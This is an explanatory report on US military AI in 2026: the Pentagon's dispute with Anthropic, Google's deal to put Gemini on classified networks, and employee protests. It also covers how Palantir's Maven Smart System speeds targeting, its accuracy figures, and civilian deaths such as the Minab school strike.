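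"Any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and few laws address military AI. In Fortune's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), legal experts say that US agencies can already buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Congress as far from passing any limits.

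On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts over parallel designations made under different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but could not label Anthropic a risk, tell other agencies to cut ties, and bar military contractors from doing unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In Washington, a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government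 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

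### Gemini on classified networks

OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google followed on 27 April 2026, when it amended an existing $200 million contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

The agreement mentions the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes it as saying that Google's AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, or domestic mass surveillance unless humans have "appropriate" oversight and control. But the agreement also says that it "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

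Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, doubts that the clause binds the Pentagon to anything. He says contracts impose duties with words like "shall not", whereas "should not" only expresses a preference. The clause also permits both uses under "appropriate" human oversight and does not say who judges what is appropriate. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which Bullock reads as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, which is incomplete because OpenAI has published only part of its contract.

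No Google rule forbade the deal, because the list had been gone for more than a year. The old list might not have stopped it either. Gemini summarises documents and drafts budgets, so its principal purpose is clearly not to injure people. The 2018 wording also covered a technology's "implementation", so a unit's use of Gemini mainly to choose targets would probably have broken the rule. But Google would be unlikely to find out. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting only "API access", meaning that its programs send requests to Gemini. Normally those requests go to Google's computers, where the company can check them for misuse. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside the military's sealed network, where it cannot see the requests.

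More than 580 employees made the same point in a letter that reached Pichai on the day Google signed, arguing that Google could be sure of avoiding such harms only by refusing all classified work. This blunt rule would also prevent the use of Gemini to translate an intercepted message about a planned bombing. Turner signed the letter although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. He had spent his holiday writing a 25-page alternative. It proposed enforceable limits on targeting and surveillance, and a review body whose objections Google could override only if it disclosed doing so. Hassabis passed it to his policy staff, who had not evaluated it by the time Google signed. Turner admits that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but says Google could then have declined to sign.

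Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The reviewers could tell what a drone swarm was for before anyone built it, but they have no comparable way to see what Gemini will be used for on a classified network.

### Employee leverage in 2018 and 2026

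Thousands of employees signed the 2018 letter, and about a dozen resigned. The April 2026 letter drew roughly 1,000 signatures, at a company with many more employees, but its signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. By July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, who wrote that management had "lost its moral compass". Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August. He had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, but he has not publicly indicated that he left because of the deal.

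DeepMind's British staff began a bid to unionize in May (Beatrice Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). In October, the departures of two more researchers drew attention, and the BBC found that others had left or were preparing to leave (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Google had not withdrawn from the agreement by then.

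The company also handled the two protests differently. In 2018 it held debates and then gave in. In 2026 employees learned of the deal from news stories and were told in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military. In 2024 Google had fired more than two dozen employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. A third of those who signed the 2026 letter asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

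Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs and cost-cutting for employees' loss of leverage. She also told Fortune that Google learned from 2018 to crack down on internal communication, shutting down many mailing lists and its internal social network. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is easy to test. Nolan left years before the 2026 deal, and organising was clearly still possible at DeepMind. When Turner criticised the Pentagon's terms in a staff channel, over 125 colleagues responded with hearts. He wrote to them privately and had about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean within a day or two.

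Turner thinks Google would care little about losing 100 ordinary engineers but could not easily replace a few top engineers, so he spent months trying to persuade Dean. His theory remains untested. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because the final deal made no binding concessions.

The change in Google's position is much easier to document. Leaving Maven meant giving up further work on a contract worth about $15 million to Google, which other technology giants had also wanted, according to The Intercept. By 2026 it had far more Pentagon business to lose. Beatrice Nolan lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could do without Google. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal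 by the end of August. Google's managers had also just seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing.

These pressures would probably have made Google sign something even if its staff had been as well organised as in 2018. They don't explain why Google seems to have accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, which faced the same threat. Google may have had to do more to convince the Pentagon that it was reliable. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had abandoned Maven, and worried that it might back out again.

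## Maven after Google: Palantir's system and the human decision to strike

After Google declined to renew its contract, Colonel Cukor called Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had helped to introduce in Afghanistan in 2011. He asked it to build the map he had wanted from Google. Manson told Hendrix that Palantir took some persuading, because it wanted to analyse the data and not just make a fancy display. Over six months, Palantir built a prototype in competition with other companies, some of which dropped out. Critics accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he denies. As far as Manson knows, nobody upheld the accusation, but she thinks he always expected Palantir to win.

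The prototype became the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources on one screen and lets people choose targets and assign weapons to them. Palantir was never the only supplier. ECS Federal, the contractor Google had worked for, kept adding and dropping companies. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 software and AI companies, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, and heard in interviews that there might have been 70. The programme sometimes gave several companies the same task to compare their approaches. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought the company maintaining them and stopped the work.

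### Two programs of record

In April 2022 the Pentagon announced that Maven would move to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, but in practice the Pentagon split the programme. NGA took the imagery work, including the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

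The split explains why some sources say Maven became a program of record in 2023 and others say 2026. NGA's part got that status in November 2023, under the name Maven. Palantir's system did not, and Probasco found that in 2024 it relied mostly on temporary, experimental funding. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) describes his memo, which also moved oversight of the system from NGA to CDAO. Feinberg allowed 30 days for the move and made the Army responsible for future contracting with Palantir, according to a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Manson thinks NGA's own Maven stays where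 it is, at least on paper.

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Palantir may receive less, but both limits far exceed the $15 million Google had expected. The number of users has also grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The total includes National Guard staff, and presumably many users never handle a target.

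### From a sensor to a strike

The system first collects data that used to be kept separately. The version at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. These can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Before this, analysts sometimes carried printouts between terminals. Cukor has said that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

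Computer-vision models then search the images, as they did in 2017, and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. The software can also suggest targets and help people rank them. Somebody has to narrow the candidates to lawful targets, and the system can display no-strike zones and the positions of friendly forces to help.

Once a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The request goes up the chain of command, and when a person approves it, the system sends the order to the unit that will fire. Analysts then use the same screen to examine the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work had previously required "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to the next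 by hand.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. An analyst can ask such a model questions in ordinary English, or have it summarise documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, or propose courses of action. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) reports the same claim as a rise from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Both are estimates of what the system could process, and nobody has published a test that supports them.

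Accounts of Claude's role in choosing targets conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Times's description fits better with the rest of the system, though a point of interest can become a target after only a few more clicks.

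Claude was the only language model in the system when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic and ordered the model removed. CSIS could not establish which, if any, of the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms would supply a replacement. If the Pentagon chooses Gemini, Google will again be supplying AI for Maven.

### How fast it is

Much of the evidence on speed comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps has run since 2020. Soldiers and software developers begin with simulations and work up to live fire at practice targets. The first strike took 743 minutes. An officer told C4ISRNET that by August 2024 soldiers could complete the "target pass" in under one minute. The phrase seems to refer to the time needed to hand a target along the chain, and probably leaves out much of the work of deciding whether to attack it.

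Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in these exercises matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. But she was studying how the corps got the software built, and she doesn't explain how anyone measured either cell's performance. The 2003 cell was also fighting an actual war. The software surely saves a lot of labour, but I wouldn't defend a ratio of exactly 100 to 1 on this evidence.

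Army leaders told Probasco they hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. By 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, was saying Maven could already work at that rate, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). That rate is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people divided the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

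The corps first used the system heavily in a real war in 2022, when it began passing "points of interest" to Ukraine, a term that avoided suggesting that the United States was choosing targets in a war with Russia. Kraus reports that the corps shared 70 of these points on some days and 267 on its busiest.

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped find the targets. According to a summary by Ben's Bites, an official added that AI was not ready to recommend the order of attack.

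The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, was far larger. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. Stanley credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. Manson cautioned that the first day's total may not be due to AI. CENTCOM had spent decades compiling a list of Iranian targets, and the pace also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. The totals show that Maven can support a very large campaign, but they don't show how many of those strikes would have happened without it.

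### How often it is right

Figures on accuracy are much scarcer. According to The Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg reported a comparison in 2024 in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Airwars writes that accuracy can also drop below 30 per cent in desert, where weather changes the look of the ground. These reports do not give the number of images or the rate of false alarms, so they have some of the same problems as the 80 per cent claimed in 2017. But they suggest that Maven's speed came with some loss of accuracy, at least when nobody checked its work.

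CSIS says that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024 and can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no newer accuracy figures to support this. Probasco has better evidence that human checks can work. Soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse switched it off, and in another case they had developers improve one that performed poorly because of the weather.

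### Two strikes that killed civilians

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in the American strikes of February 2024. His brother told Airwars that a missile hit a parked car a few metres from him, and that the family took two days to gather his remains. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi, and sent the family a letter of condolence.

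Airwars links al-Rawi's death to Maven through Moore's statement about that night's targets. A CENTCOM spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process," but then undermined that answer by saying CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. It is reasonable to suspect that Maven helped select the target, but there is no evidence that a software error killed al-Rawi. The analysts might have identified the car correctly and failed to see him.

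CENTCOM's reply also weakens one of the better arguments for Maven. People told Manson that such systems could make the military more accountable, because the software tags every piece of data and investigators can trace it. That only helps if somebody keeps the record and looks at it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

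There is much more evidence about the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the Iranian town of Minab, which two American Tomahawk missiles hit on the first day of the war. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that at least 123 were children. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was inside the compound until a wall separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times.

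In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the people who built the target list were at fault for missing the changes. The former officials he interviewed said AI would probably have caught the error, since software can compare old and new satellite images and even an internet search would have turned up the school. They based this partly on how the military normally selects targets.

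Later reports drew on the Pentagon's own inquiry, which it has not released:

- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the relevant systems did not communicate, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
- Officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", three sources told CNN. The warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's software for developing targets, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
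- In September, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on Palantir's AI technology had contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts can be reconciled if people put an out-of-date entry in a database, the software offered it as a target, and other people approved it without checking. In that case, blaming only humans or only AI misses how the two failed together. But the accounts all come from anonymous sources, and the inquiry was still unpublished in late October. David Petraeus, a retired general, said then that he believed a human had made the final decision in the strike that killed the children, and he is probably right.

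### Whether a person still decides

The Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson pointed out to Hendrix that this does not require a human in the loop, although American officials often say there will always be one. A person who supervises many decisions without making each one could satisfy the policy's wording.

Manson also learned that in 2023 and 2024 the system's creators described a decision cycle with six points at which people took part. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and the person was becoming a supervisor at one. A commander still makes the final decision to strike, but the software increasingly influences which targets reach the commander and what the commander knows about them.

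The value of that last step depends partly on how much time the officer has. One officer estimated being able to sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, if the officer does nothing else. The lost 75 seconds may not have been spent on judgement, so time per target is a poor measure without knowing how officers use it. If Cukor's figure of 97 per cent applied here, an officer with two minutes would have spent less than four seconds thinking and the rest fetching data, and 45 seconds with the data already on the screen would be a large improvement. This is only an illustration, because Cukor was talking loosely about analysts in general.

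The campaign totals are even less informative, and nobody outside the military can work out from these numbers how long anyone spent on the school in Minab. Dividing 38 days by 13,000 targets gives about four minutes each, but many people were working at once, and analysts had examined some targets years before.

The Pentagon's case for speed is strongest for moving targets. A missile launcher may drive away or fire while officers are still passing messages between offices. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, says, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." Slower human methods have a poor record too. A US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 without any help from Maven. One member of the Maven team blamed the delay in putting AI on drone feeds, which he attributed to Google's resistance. His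 claim is speculative, but Maven should still be compared with the error-prone way strikes were actually carried out without it.

None of this justifies the same haste with a building that has stood in one place for years. The military could have taken another day to check the school.

Critics worry that approval will become a formality. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Israel used a different system, Lavender, in Gaza, and an Israeli intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each of its targets and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". We cannot infer from Lavender how American officers behave, but its use shows that an army can keep a person in the loop who contributes very little. General Shanahan now warns of a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

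An officer can catch a targeting error only with information that reveals it. If one target in 20 is wrong, an officer approving 80 an hour would encounter four wrong ones in that time. If the screen shows the same outdated information that caused the software's error, looking at it for another minute won't help. The officer needs a recent image or another analyst's view, and enough time and authority to delay the strike. Knowing how often officers reject the targets Maven suggests would be very useful. Manson says the military would also have to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses to check a target.

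Faster approval can also distract from whether the strikes are worth making. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed to most oil tankers.

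The human role may shrink further. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the Maven Smart System could in theory go beyond proposing targets for people to review and start "doing targeting off of it", which the official called "a big deal". Donahue told Manson that he considered Maven a weapons system, which Shanahan had always denied. Donahue also said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated."
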